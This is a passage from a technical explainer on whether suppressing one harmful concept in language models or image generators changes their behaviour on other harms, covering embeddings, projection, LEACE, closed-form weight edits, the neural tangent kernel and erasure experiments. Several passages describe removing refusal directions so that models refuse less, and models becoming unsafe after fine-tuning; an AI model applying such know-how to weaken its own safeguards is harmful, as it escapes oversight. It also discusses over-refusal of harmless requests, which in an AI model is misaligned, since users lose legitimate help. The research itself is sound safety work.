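# Does suppressing one harmful concept in an AI model change its behaviour on other harms?

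## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Developers can use several techniques to stop an AI model from producing one kind of harmful content, and this sometimes changes the model's behaviour on other kinds. For instance, a language model that has stopped helping with theft may also stop explaining how to build a bomb. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses that example, but measures the effect with 100 mixed harmful requests in training and 100 different ones in testing.

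Suppression is any change to a model meant to stop it producing one kind of content. A harm category is a class of harmful content in a benchmark or a company's policy, such as malware, hate speech or nudity. Spillover is a change in the model's behaviour on a category that the suppression did not target, and it can make that behaviour more or less harmful. The open question is whether spillover reaches categories far from the target in meaning and, where it seems to, what causes it. Most proposed answers concern how a model represents concepts internally.

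### Embeddings, directions and similarity

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first converts a word, prompt or image into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, and inputs with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Each layer of the network then computes a new vector from the previous one. These intermediate vectors are called activations.

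A vector with a thousand entries marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property increases. One input can lie far along many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a picture of the Matterhorn might score high on "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" together. To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers can average the activations that harmful requests produce, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists it as still lacking rigorous proof, although many experiments support a weaker form in which some concepts, but not all, correspond to directions.

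Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so the value depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. If a model's directions for theft and for bombs had the same cosine similarity, pushing an activation along one would also push it about 0.71 times as far along the other.

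Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary for some simple linear models, because it depends on how training penalises large weights. A high value between two harms is a reason to look for spillover, but only testing the model's behaviour can establish it.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Much of the evidence comes from text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The prompt steers this process through two components. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings, roughly one per word, and cross-attention feeds those embeddings into the picture as it forms. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced cross-attention to these models.

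Cross-attention works by matching. The network computes a query for each region of the image, and a key and a value for each word. It compares the region's query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of erasure methods, give the formula as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

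where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For "a horse in a field", the regions where the horse is forming draw mainly on the value for "horse". The same matrices produce the keys and values for every word the model knows, so an edit to them aimed at "horse" can in principle reach any other prompt.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX differ from older ones in that they process text and image together in one joint attention operation (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*). Many erasure methods were written for the older design and do not transfer directly, which limits how far results from older generators apply to current ones.

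### Three ways to suppress content

Concept erasure edits a model, usually an image generator, so that it no longer produces a named concept, such as an object, an artist's style, a celebrity's face or nudity. One common edit replaces the concept with another. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes this edit using a target concept, a guide concept to replace it, and a set of concepts to preserve. The method computes new key and value matrices that process the target's embedding as if it were the guide's, while changing the output for the preserved concepts as little as possible. Other methods retrain parts of the network, or leave the weights unchanged and intervene during image generation. Xie and colleagues explain that concept erasure assumes concepts are at least partly separate inside the model. Entanglement is an overlap between the internal representations of two concepts.

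In refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train a language model to give those refusals. They usually add a retain set, examples that keep other behaviour unchanged, because a model trained only on refusals may start refusing harmless requests too. Researchers can also change refusal by editing the model's activations directly. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions by subtracting the average activation for 32 harmless prompts from the average for 32 prompts that the model should refuse. Adding such a direction to the activations makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. Removing refusal is the opposite of suppressing a harmful concept, but it probes the same internal structure, so both kinds of experiment are relevant to the question.

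Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove knowledge or behaviour that a model has already learned. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for cases where developers specify the exact training examples to forget and the result should be nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without them. Much of the literature on language models uses the word more loosely, applying it to lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling the activations that certain inputs produce, and training a model to reply that it does not know. These looser methods matter most for spillover because developers can aim them at a category of harm, such as bomb-making, without a list of the training documents responsible for it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, state the general aim as removing a target's influence while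 preserving other capabilities. Spillover violates the aim of preserving other capabilities, even when a safety team would welcome it.

### Three outcomes under one name

Researchers write of ripple effects, side effects and collateral damage, and these terms cover quite different results.

In the theft and bomb example, suppressing one harmful concept also reduces other harmful content. Most developers would welcome this, since nobody can write training examples for every possible harm.

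Refusals of other harms can also weaken. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* discusses earlier findings in which a model trained to accept unsafe requests in one area began to behave unsafely in many others. Most such cases start with training that removes refusals, but suppression could have a similar effect by accident because it also involves further training. Zhang and colleagues caution that even fine-tuning on harmless conversations may compromise a model's safety.

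Lastly, suppressing a concept can damage harmless content. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" from an image generator affected "red bus", and that erasing "couch" caused a potted plant to take on the blue that the prompt had assigned to the couch. In language models, this damage usually takes the form of over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. A typical test question is "How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?", which uses a violent verb to make a harmless request.

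A single score can fail to distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything. If a benchmark credits every refusal, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on untargeted harms. Its refusal of harmless questions shows up only if someone also tests it on them, for example by asking about bed bugs.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Suppose developers suppress instructions for theft and then test credit card fraud (a near harm), racist jokes (a distant harm) and baking bread (a distant harmless subject). Four explanations of spillover predict different results.

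All harms may share an internal component. If the model represents theft, fraud and racist jokes partly through one "harmful" direction, editing that direction should affect all three but not a harmless concept such as bread. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for such a direction. It describes 55 probes trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, each a simple classifier that finds a direction separating one type of harm from harmless prompts. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55. But the harmless prompts for every probe were ordinary instructions from the same dataset, which may explain part of the overlap. The shared component might also be the refusal that harms trigger. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models have distinct directions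 for harmfulness and refusal, and the harmfulness direction may vary between categories while the refusal direction is more consistent. If the shared component is refusal, a strong edit would also affect requests about bread, since Joad and colleagues found that pushing activations along refusal directions increased refusals of both harmless and harmful requests.

If side effects depend on overlap between particular concepts, they should be more local. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, define an entanglement coefficient for image generators as the fraction of a concept's region in activation space that other concepts also occupy. They estimate it at 0.89 for "dog", whose neighbours include "puppy" and "labrador", and at 0.27 for "castle". Distant concepts add almost nothing to the coefficient. On this account, suppressing theft should change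 how the model handles fraud but not racist jokes. It should also impair the model on locksmithing, which is harmless but close to theft. Testing locksmithing is therefore useful, because suppressing a component specific to harm would not affect it. However, an erasure method that learns from reference images may also suppress concepts that are unrelated in meaning but similar in shape or pose (*Beyond Text Prompts*, 2026).

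General degradation is a loss of ability or quality that affects all outputs, whatever their subject. For example, a model that produces only gibberish can't give instructions for making either bombs or bread. *Z-Erase* (2026) documents an extreme case in which erasure methods designed for earlier image generators made the output of a newer type collapse altogether. Researchers can check for general degradation by testing the model on a harmless subject, preferably one that the retain set does not cover. If the retain set contains questions about cooking, training protects the model's answers about cooking while the damage persists elsewhere, and the resulting pattern looks just like a shared harm component.

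The change may also be a measurement error. Studies use a detector (a classifier, word list or judge model) to classify whether an output is harmful or is a refusal, and suppression can change the style of outputs in ways that cause the detector to misclassify them.

| Explanation | Near harm (card fraud) | Distant harm (racist jokes) | Distant harmless subject (baking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component shared by all harms | Changes | Changes | No change, unless the component is refusal itself |
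| Overlap between two concepts | Changes | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| General degradation | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse, unless the retain set protects it |
| Measurement error | Apparent change where the detector misreads | The same | The same; a second detector or human readers may not find it |

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same experiment. Tests on harmful categories alone settle little, because a shared component and general degradation both predict less usable help with fraud and fewer racist jokes. Their predictions differ only in the table's harmless column.

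### What "distant" means

The predictions also depend on how researchers measure distance, and their methods differ. Wang and colleagues treat a candidate concept as a neighbour when the cosine distance between its average activation and the target's is small relative to the other pairs in the pool. *RippleBench* (2025) sorts test questions into bands of increasing semantic distance from a source concept, so that a side effect appears as a curve over distance. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to pick unrelated concepts, because the text encoder in FLUX embeds whole sentences, which makes the standard similarity measures less effective. Zhang and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for harmful questions that were absent from training, which is a weaker condition than being far from the training questions. After training on shoplifting, for example,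 a new question about burglary would qualify.

Whether two concepts overlap can depend on the model in which they are measured. Wang and colleagues applied the same estimator to two text encoders. They found that nine of ten concepts overlapped in the encoder of SDXL, an older image generator, but none of the five they tested in FLUX's T5 encoder had any measurable overlap.

Even with a fixed measure, topic is only one way in which harms can be close or far apart. Answers about different crimes may share whole steps. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, false identity papers appear in both an answer about buying a handgun under age and one about getting a bomb through airport security. Harmful answers may also share an opening phrase such as "Here's a plan", a layout in numbered steps, or only the fact that they are forbidden. Whether something is forbidden does not follow topic closely.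 Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of each prompt in their 11 refusal categories without showing it the categories. Every category spanned many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11.

An experimenter can separate some of these links by testing topics that share one feature but not another. Instructions for theft are forbidden and have numbered steps. A racist joke is also forbidden but has no steps, while a bread recipe has steps but is allowed. If suppressing the theft instructions changes the jokes but not the recipes, the layout of the answers is unlikely to be the cause.

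## How editing one direction can change another: the mathematics

A developer who wants to suppress theft instructions can remove a direction from the model's activations, rewrite one of its weight matrices, or train the model on refusals. For each method, a short calculation predicts how much the edit will affect any other concept. The effect always depends on the overlap between the two concepts' vectors, but the calculation weights that overlap differently for each method, and two concepts with a cosine similarity of 0 can still affect each other.

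### Removing a direction

Let $a$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the unwanted concept, and let $x$ be an activation. The dot product $a \cdot x$ is the reading of $x$ along $a$, meaning how far $x$ lies in that direction. Projection subtracts that part of the activation:

$$x' = x - (a\cdot x)\,a$$

The reading along $a$ is now 0. For a second concept with unit direction $b$, the reading becomes

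$$b\cdot x' = b\cdot x - (a\cdot b)(a\cdot x)$$

Since both vectors have length 1, $a \cdot b$ is their cosine similarity. The reading along $b$ therefore falls by the cosine times the amount of the unwanted concept in the input. If the cosine is negative, the reading rises, so removing one harmful concept can strengthen another.

An input that lies entirely along $b$ loses a fraction of its reading equal to the squared cosine between the two directions. The loss is 64% at a cosine of 0.8, 25% at 0.5 and only 1% at 0.1. Because the cosine is squared, a small overlap between the directions has almost no effect on inputs of this kind.

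Removing one harm's direction has a larger effect on inputs that combine both harms. Suppose the unit directions $a$ for theft and $b$ for racism have a cosine of 0.1, and a racist joke about a burglary has the activation $10a + b$. Its reading along the racism direction is 2, and half of that comes from the theft component. Removing the theft direction cuts the reading to 0.99. If a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the reading exceeds 1.5, the model would refuse the joke before the edit but write it afterwards, although the edit removed only 1% of the joke's racist component. The reading for a racist joke with no theft would barely change.

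### When the data changes the angle

Plain projection treats all directions alike, but some entries of an activation vary much more than others, and many vary together. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) describes a method that accounts for this when removing a concept from a set of vectors, so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. A linear classifier multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. The method first whitens the data, transforming it so that every direction has the same variance and no two entries are correlated. It then projects out the concept and reverses the whitening.

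For a concept that is either present or absent, let $\delta$ be the difference between the average vector with the concept and the average without it. Let $\mu$ be the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The three steps reduce to

$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Now take a second concept whose own difference in averages is $\gamma$. The same formula turns $\gamma$ into

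$$\gamma' = \gamma - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma}{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

LEACE leaves the second concept unchanged when $\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma$ is 0, which means that the two differences are perpendicular after whitening. The ordinary angle between them can be quite different. Suppose activations have two entries, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.6 between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a whitened cosine of −0.6, so erasing one concept removes 36% of the other's squared length in whitened space. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.51 but a whitened cosine of 0, so erasing the first concept does not change the second.

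In a comparison on language models in *LEACE*, an eraser without the covariance correction did more collateral damage than LEACE, while erasing random directions did almost none. The result for random directions suggests that removing a few directions is not destructive in itself, and that the damage came from which directions the erasers removed.

Covariance in the model also reflects facts about the world. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays in which 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without one. Any accurate linear score for collapsed lungs must therefore be higher, on average, for images with tubes. But erasing the tube concept with LEACE makes the two averages equal, so the score becomes either useless or distorted. The paper proves that this conflict arises whenever two attributes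 are statistically associated.

He and colleagues also derive the size of the distortion for an idealised case with normally distributed scores. Suppose a score ranks a patient with a collapsed lung above one without it 90% of the time when both patients have tubes or neither does. If tubes and collapsed lungs are as strongly associated as they were in the X-rays, erasing the tube concept lowers that figure to about 62% for a patient with both compared with a patient with neither. Comparing a patient who has only a collapsed lung with one who has only a tube becomes easier, but such pairs are rarer. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the predicted losses tracked the measured ones in all four vision models tested.

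By the same argument, if most images of weapons in a model's data are also violent, erasing weapons will also remove some of the model's linear information about violence. This spillover between two particular concepts doesn't require a general "harmful" direction. The argument applies only to information that a linear function can recover. A small neural network may still recover the erased attribute, and a generator's layers are also nonlinear.

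### Rewriting a weight matrix

Concept erasure in image generators often changes the weights instead of the activations. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced an edit that solves for the new weights directly, without training, so it takes less than a minute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses this edit as a baseline, partly because it works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

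The edit replaces a target concept with a guide concept, as described earlier. Let $W_0$ be the original key or value matrix, $W$ the new one, $e$ the embedding to erase, and $v^*$ the original output for the guide (for an artist's name, the guide can be "art"). The embeddings to preserve, $p_j$, form the retain set. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the objective in a form equivalent to

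$$\min_W\; \|We - v^*\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j \|Wp_j - W_0p_j\|^2 + \lambda_2\|W-W_0\|^2$$

The last term penalises any change to the matrix. To find the minimum, write $W = W_0 + \Delta W$, let $r = v^* - W_0e$ be the intended change in the target's output, and set the derivative to zero. This gives

$$\Delta W\,M = r\,e^{T}, \qquad M = ee^{T} + \lambda_1\sum_j p_jp_j^{T} + \lambda_2 I$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $M$ gives the update, and applying it to any embedding $c$ gives the change in that concept's output:

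$$\Delta W\,c = (e^{T}M^{-1}c)\;r$$

The bracket is a single number, so the edit moves every concept along the same line $r$, by different distances. If a developer replaces one painter with "art", the spillover on another painter is a partial version of the same replacement.

With unit vectors, an empty retain set and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ (a value Gong and colleagues use), the bracket equals the cosine between $c$ and $e$, divided by 1.1. The target moves by 0.91 of the intended change, a concept at cosine 0.8 by 0.73, and one at cosine 0.3 by 0.27. Related concepts change much more than under projection, because the effect here grows with the cosine, whereas under projection it grows with the cosine squared. Gandikota and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes doctors female and might do the same to teachers. The penalty on changing the matrix cannot prevent this, because it restrains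 all directions equally.

A retain set can reduce an edit's effect on a concept close to the target. Adding the concept at cosine 0.8 to the retain set with a weight of 1 cuts that concept's change from 0.73 to 0.14, but also lowers the target's from 0.91 to 0.81. Protecting one concept also alters how much the edit changes concepts that are neither the target nor in the retain set, such as A, B and C in the table below.

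| Concept | Cosine with target | Cosine with retained concept | Change with no retain set | Change with retain weight 1 | Change with exact protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Retained concept | 0.8 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0 |
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.27 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.70 | −1.11 |

With the retain set, the edit responds to $1.1e - 0.8p$ instead of $e$ alone. It must still move the target, so it uses the part of the target that the retained concept lacks. Concept A overlaps with that part and now moves twice as far. Concept C does not overlap with the target, but it moves by 0.70 in the opposite direction because it resembles the retained concept. The retain set can therefore cause a side effect on a distant concept that shares no component with the target.

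The last column uses a remedy that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues propose in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. They prove that under the usual edit, a retained concept can still move by at least a fixed fraction of the target's change. That fraction depends on how much the two concepts overlap after $M$ reweights the space. Their edit leaves the retained embeddings, and every combination of them, exactly where they were, but A, B and C lie outside that set and fare worse. Another step in the method picks the guide concept to make $r$ smaller, which would shrink every value in the column. A concept with almost no overlap with either vector would barely move in any of these cases.

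The same equation applies to general degradation. When a developer erases many concepts at once, each adds a term to the change in $c$, and terms that point towards the same guide accumulate. Gandikota and colleagues took a set of 1,000 artists, erased up to all of them and retained the rest. They then generated images from everyday captions, which were harmless and had little to do with any one artist. They measured quality with FID, a score for how much generated images as a group differ from real ones, where lower is better. FID was 14.5 for the original model, 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500.

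Small edits can affect other concepts much less. The same team erased ten objects one at a time, including a church and a French horn, with no retained concepts. A classifier's accuracy on images of the erased object fell from 78% to 3% on average, while its accuracy on the other nine went from 78% to 80%. The keys and values for those nine may still have changed, because a picture of a golf ball can change a good deal and still be recognisable as one.

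### Training on examples

Refusal training and most unlearning adjust the weights by gradient descent. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on a prompt $x$, which is low when the model is likely to give the desired response. The gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ lists how the loss would change with each weight in the model. One training step on $x$ moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against that gradient, and the loss on another prompt $x'$ then changes by approximately

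$$\Delta\ell(x') \approx -\eta\;\nabla\ell(x')\cdot\nabla\ell(x)$$

Suppose $x$ asks for help with theft, $x'$ asks how to build a bomb, and the model should refuse both. If the inner product is positive, training the model to refuse the theft request also makes it more likely to refuse the bomb question. If the inner product is zero, the training has no effect on the bomb question, and if it is negative, the model becomes less likely to refuse it.

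Each gradient combines the error in the model's output with the output's sensitivity to the weights. The inner product of the two prompts' sensitivities is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It is easy to compute for a linear last layer. Let the output be $z = Vh$, where $h$ is the activation entering the layer, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. A step on $x$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\,g h^{T}$, so the output for $x'$, whose activation is $h'$, changes by

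$$\Delta z' = -\eta\,(h\cdot h')\,g$$

The kernel is now the dot product of the two activations. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) derives the corresponding result for two concepts trained in the same step. Each concept's update contains the other's gradient, scaled by the overlap of their activations.

This is the same as the weight edit without $M$. If the retain set is used only to keep certain outputs unchanged, it has no effect on the first step, because those outputs have not yet moved. It counteracts drift in later steps. The kernel is a dot product, not a cosine, so the lengths of the activations also matter. If the activation for the bomb question is twice as long as the one for theft and the cosine between them is 0.3, the output for the bomb question moves 0.6 times as far as the output for theft.

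The same change in a language model's outputs can also have very different effects on its behaviour, because the model converts those outputs into probabilities. Adding 2 to the log-odds of refusing raises the chance of refusal from 5% to 28%, but from 95% only to 99%. If the model already refuses nearly all requests in a category, spillover that increases refusal will therefore look small there, whatever the kernel is.

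In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the kernel during refusal training. They trained three language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". The researchers compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 that only sounded harmful and 25 normal ones. The kernel between the first two groups was high and stayed fairly stable during training, which fits with the refusal rates for both groups rising together.

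To reduce this, Lu and colleagues added an earlier stage of training that separates the activations of harmful prompts from those of prompts that only sound harmful, and over-refusal fell. They also prove that a weighted product of two prompts' activations sets an upper limit on the kernel, so lowering the product restricts the coupling without fixing its exact size. The experiment is good evidence that overlap spreads refusals to prompts with similar wording. It is weaker evidence about distant harms, because the 25 harmful prompts formed a single group and the comparisons did not include the kernel between, say, theft and hate speech.

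The formula holds for one small step, but training takes thousands. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) recounts Jacot and colleagues' proof that the kernel stays constant in infinitely wide networks. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists further assumptions, including an infinitely small learning rate and weights that end training close to their initial values. No deployed model meets these conditions exactly. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that fine-tuned models stay close to the original without measuring how close.

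*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes mostly in size during fine-tuning, while its directional structure remains stable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the similarity between two examples stays fairly steady. If these results hold more generally, a kernel computed before training gives a rough forecast of which harms will move together. It also gives a testable prediction that effects between two harms run in both directions, because inner products are the same in either order. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry of this kind for a single step. If training on theft changes the model's behaviour on hate speech, but training on hate speech doesn't change its behaviour on theft, the initial kernel can't be the whole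 explanation. Different starting refusal rates or changes in the kernel later in training could account for the difference.

### A component common to all harms

All three calculations take the overlap between two concepts as given. A simple model shows how that overlap could arise between harms with unrelated subjects. Suppose the direction for each category $i$ is

$$u_i = m + s_i$$

where $m$ is the same for every harm and $s_i$ is specific to one category. If the specific parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other, the cosine between any two categories is

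$$\cos(u_i,u_j) = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|s\|^2}$$

With a shared part of length 2 and specific parts of length 1, every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.8, including theft and racist jokes. Projecting out the theft direction would then reduce the racism reading by 64% for an input lying along the racism direction, even though the two subjects have only harmfulness in common.

*Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in an image generator. Subtracting separate vectors for "gull" and "sparrows" removes their shared bird features twice, which makes images of other birds worse. The paper's method instead subtracts one vector, computed from a prompt that contains both words.

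Subtracting the shared part $m$ from each category direction tests whether it explains the cosines. If it does, they should drop to about 0. If theft and fraud still have a high cosine, they share something more specific. The simplest estimate of $m$ is the average of all the category directions, but subtracting that average forces the remainders to sum to zero. For $k$ unrelated categories with remainders of equal length, the average cosine is then $-1/(k-1)$. With five categories that is −0.25, which could be mistaken for a real opposition between harms. Estimating $m$ from categories outside the comparison avoids most of the problem.

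A shared part may also have nothing to do with harm. Embeddings of texts on different subjects often share a large average. If that average has length 3, and a theft request and a bread recipe each add a part of length 1, perpendicular to it and to each other, the two embeddings have a cosine of 0.9. Researchers usually compute a harm direction by subtracting a harmless average from a harmful one, which cancels this general mean. But using the same harmless prompts for every category creates a new overlap, because each direction then contains the same subtracted vector. If the category averages and the harmless average differ from the general mean by perpendicular vectors of equal length, every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, even with no shared harm component. The 55 probes described earlier have this weakness. Using separate harmless prompts for each category would remove it, ideally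 on neighbouring subjects, such as locksmithing for theft.

The source of the text can have the same effect. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) model an embedding as the sum of content, known confounders such as language or publication, and other factors, and show how the confounders enter every dot product. In one multilingual search task, erasing language with LEACE increased the share of documents whose true counterpart ranked first, from 18% to 83%. If all the harmful prompts in a study come from one benchmark and all the harmless ones from another, the apparent harm direction may partly reflect the difference between the benchmarks. They add that erasing a confounder can distort the remaining content, so low cosines after the subtraction need the same caution as high ones before it.

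An intervention tests the model more directly. Removing only $m$ should affect every harm, whereas removing only the part specific to theft should affect theft and little else. Both tests need the harmless comparison described earlier.

### Chance overlap and unused directions

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Their cosines average 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so the standard deviation is about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 between two harm directions is therefore more than six standard deviations above the random average. But a statistically significant overlap can still produce little spillover. With a cosine of 0.1, projecting out one direction reduces the reading of an input that lies along the other by only 1%.

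The random baseline also underestimates the cosines that arise by chance in real activations, which do not spread evenly over all their dimensions. If most of the variation lies in about 100 of them, chance alone produces cosines of around 0.1. A better baseline for refusal directions would be the cosines between directions for unrelated harmless topics, computed in the same model with the same procedure.

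Even a large, genuine overlap may not affect behaviour. Researchers may be able to read a concept from a direction that later layers ignore, and an edit can then remove that reading without changing the model's answers. *LEACE* found that the layers where a concept was easiest to read were not the ones where the model relied on it most. An edit can also change the model's answers without changing any linear probe's reading, because a later layer may use a combination of directions that no such probe detects.

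## Erasing concepts from image generators

Vector calculations predict how far an edit moves a model's internal representations, but that movement may not change the picture. Researchers can test this directly in image generators by erasing one concept, asking the edited model for other concepts, and using a classifier to count how many still appear. Most of these studies use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator from 2022, and test it on harmless objects such as dogs and castles.

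### What erasing one concept does to 25 others

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, assembled 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has an anchor, such as the English springer (a breed of spaniel), and four concepts that an image classifier often listed among its guesses for pictures of the anchor. To erase a concept, they trained the model to treat its name like an empty prompt. They then generated 500 images of each of the 25 concepts and counted an image as recognised if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. The damage that erasing $e$ does to concept $c$ is

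$$\Delta(e,c) = G_0(c) - G_e(c)$$

where $G_0$ is the share of images recognised before the erasure and $G_e$ the share afterwards. Each pair of concepts fills one cell of a matrix.

After the team erased "English springer", the classifier recognised no springers and far fewer of the other four dogs. Recognition of almost everything else stayed the same. The rest of the matrix looks similar, and so does a second matrix for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Bui and colleagues call this property locality, meaning that an erasure strongly affects only the concepts close to its target.

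The matrix is also asymmetric, since erasing one concept can damage a second more than erasing the second damages the first. The symmetry of a single training step therefore doesn't hold for a complete erasure, perhaps because the two concepts start with different recognition rates or because their overlap changes over the roughly 1,000 steps.

Two concepts broke the pattern of locality. The model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) after every erasure, however unrelated. The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60–80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the two fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector, which that model drew poorly, so the fragility seems to come from weak learning rather than anything particular to oboes. Log-odds may explain this, as they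 did for refusal rates. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a 99% rate to 97%, but a 60% rate to 36%. A small disturbance that reaches every concept would then be visible only in the weakly learned ones.

The effects may also look local partly because of how they were measured. The team chose each anchor's neighbours from a classifier's guesses, so neighbouring concepts can easily displace each other from its top five. After a slight change to an image of a spaniel, "setter" can displace "spaniel", but few concepts could displace "school bus" after an equal change to an image of one. Bui and colleagues say that more sensitive scores, such as the classifier's confidence, still detect weak effects on distant concepts, and they claim only that the effects do not spread strongly.

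They also erased "gun", "nudity", "Taylor Swift" and "Van Gogh". Erasing "gun" or "nudity" barely affected the 25 harmless concepts, apart from the oboe and the bell cote. This is good evidence that erasing one harmful concept doesn't have to damage a model in general. But the matrix has no column for blood, violence or any other harm, so it can't show whether erasing "gun" changes how the model draws a stabbing. The model should still be able to draw harmless things like school buses whether "gun" shares a component with all harms or overlaps only with a few close concepts, so these results don't favour either explanation.

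Erasing many concepts at once, as a safety team with a long list of harms might want to, can damage unrelated concepts. Bui and colleagues erased 25 concepts together and tested 75 others, 50 of them unrelated to the erased ones. They tried ESD, a method introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which trains the model's output for a concept's name to move away from the concept. Average recognition of the 75 fell from 96.8% to 72.1%, and recognition of furniture, a distant subject, fell from 96.8% to 64.6%. With UCE, a fast edit to the cross-attention matrices that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, only 0.1% of the images were recognisable. When Gandikota's team had used UCE to erase ten objects one at a time, it did no measurable harm to the other nine. Spillover onto distant concepts can therefore come from the number of erasures, without any special link between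 the concepts.

The damage to other concepts also depends on the replacement. In another experiment, the team redirected each anchor to seven replacements in turn. A synonym caused the least damage but also erased the least. Redirecting to a close relative, such as a garbage truck to a moving van, preserved other concepts best, and an unrelated replacement did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A spillover figure for "nudity" could therefore change if a different replacement were used.

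### Neighbours, associations and broader categories

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests the effect of distance on a finer scale. Its 5,056 prompts cover 79 everyday objects with up to three attributes each, as in "small red wooden car". The researchers applied six erasure methods and measured each prompt's distance from the target by the cosine similarity of the text embeddings and by the number of attributes that differ. Accuracy on concepts that the edit should have preserved rose with distance from the target, which agrees with Bui and colleagues.

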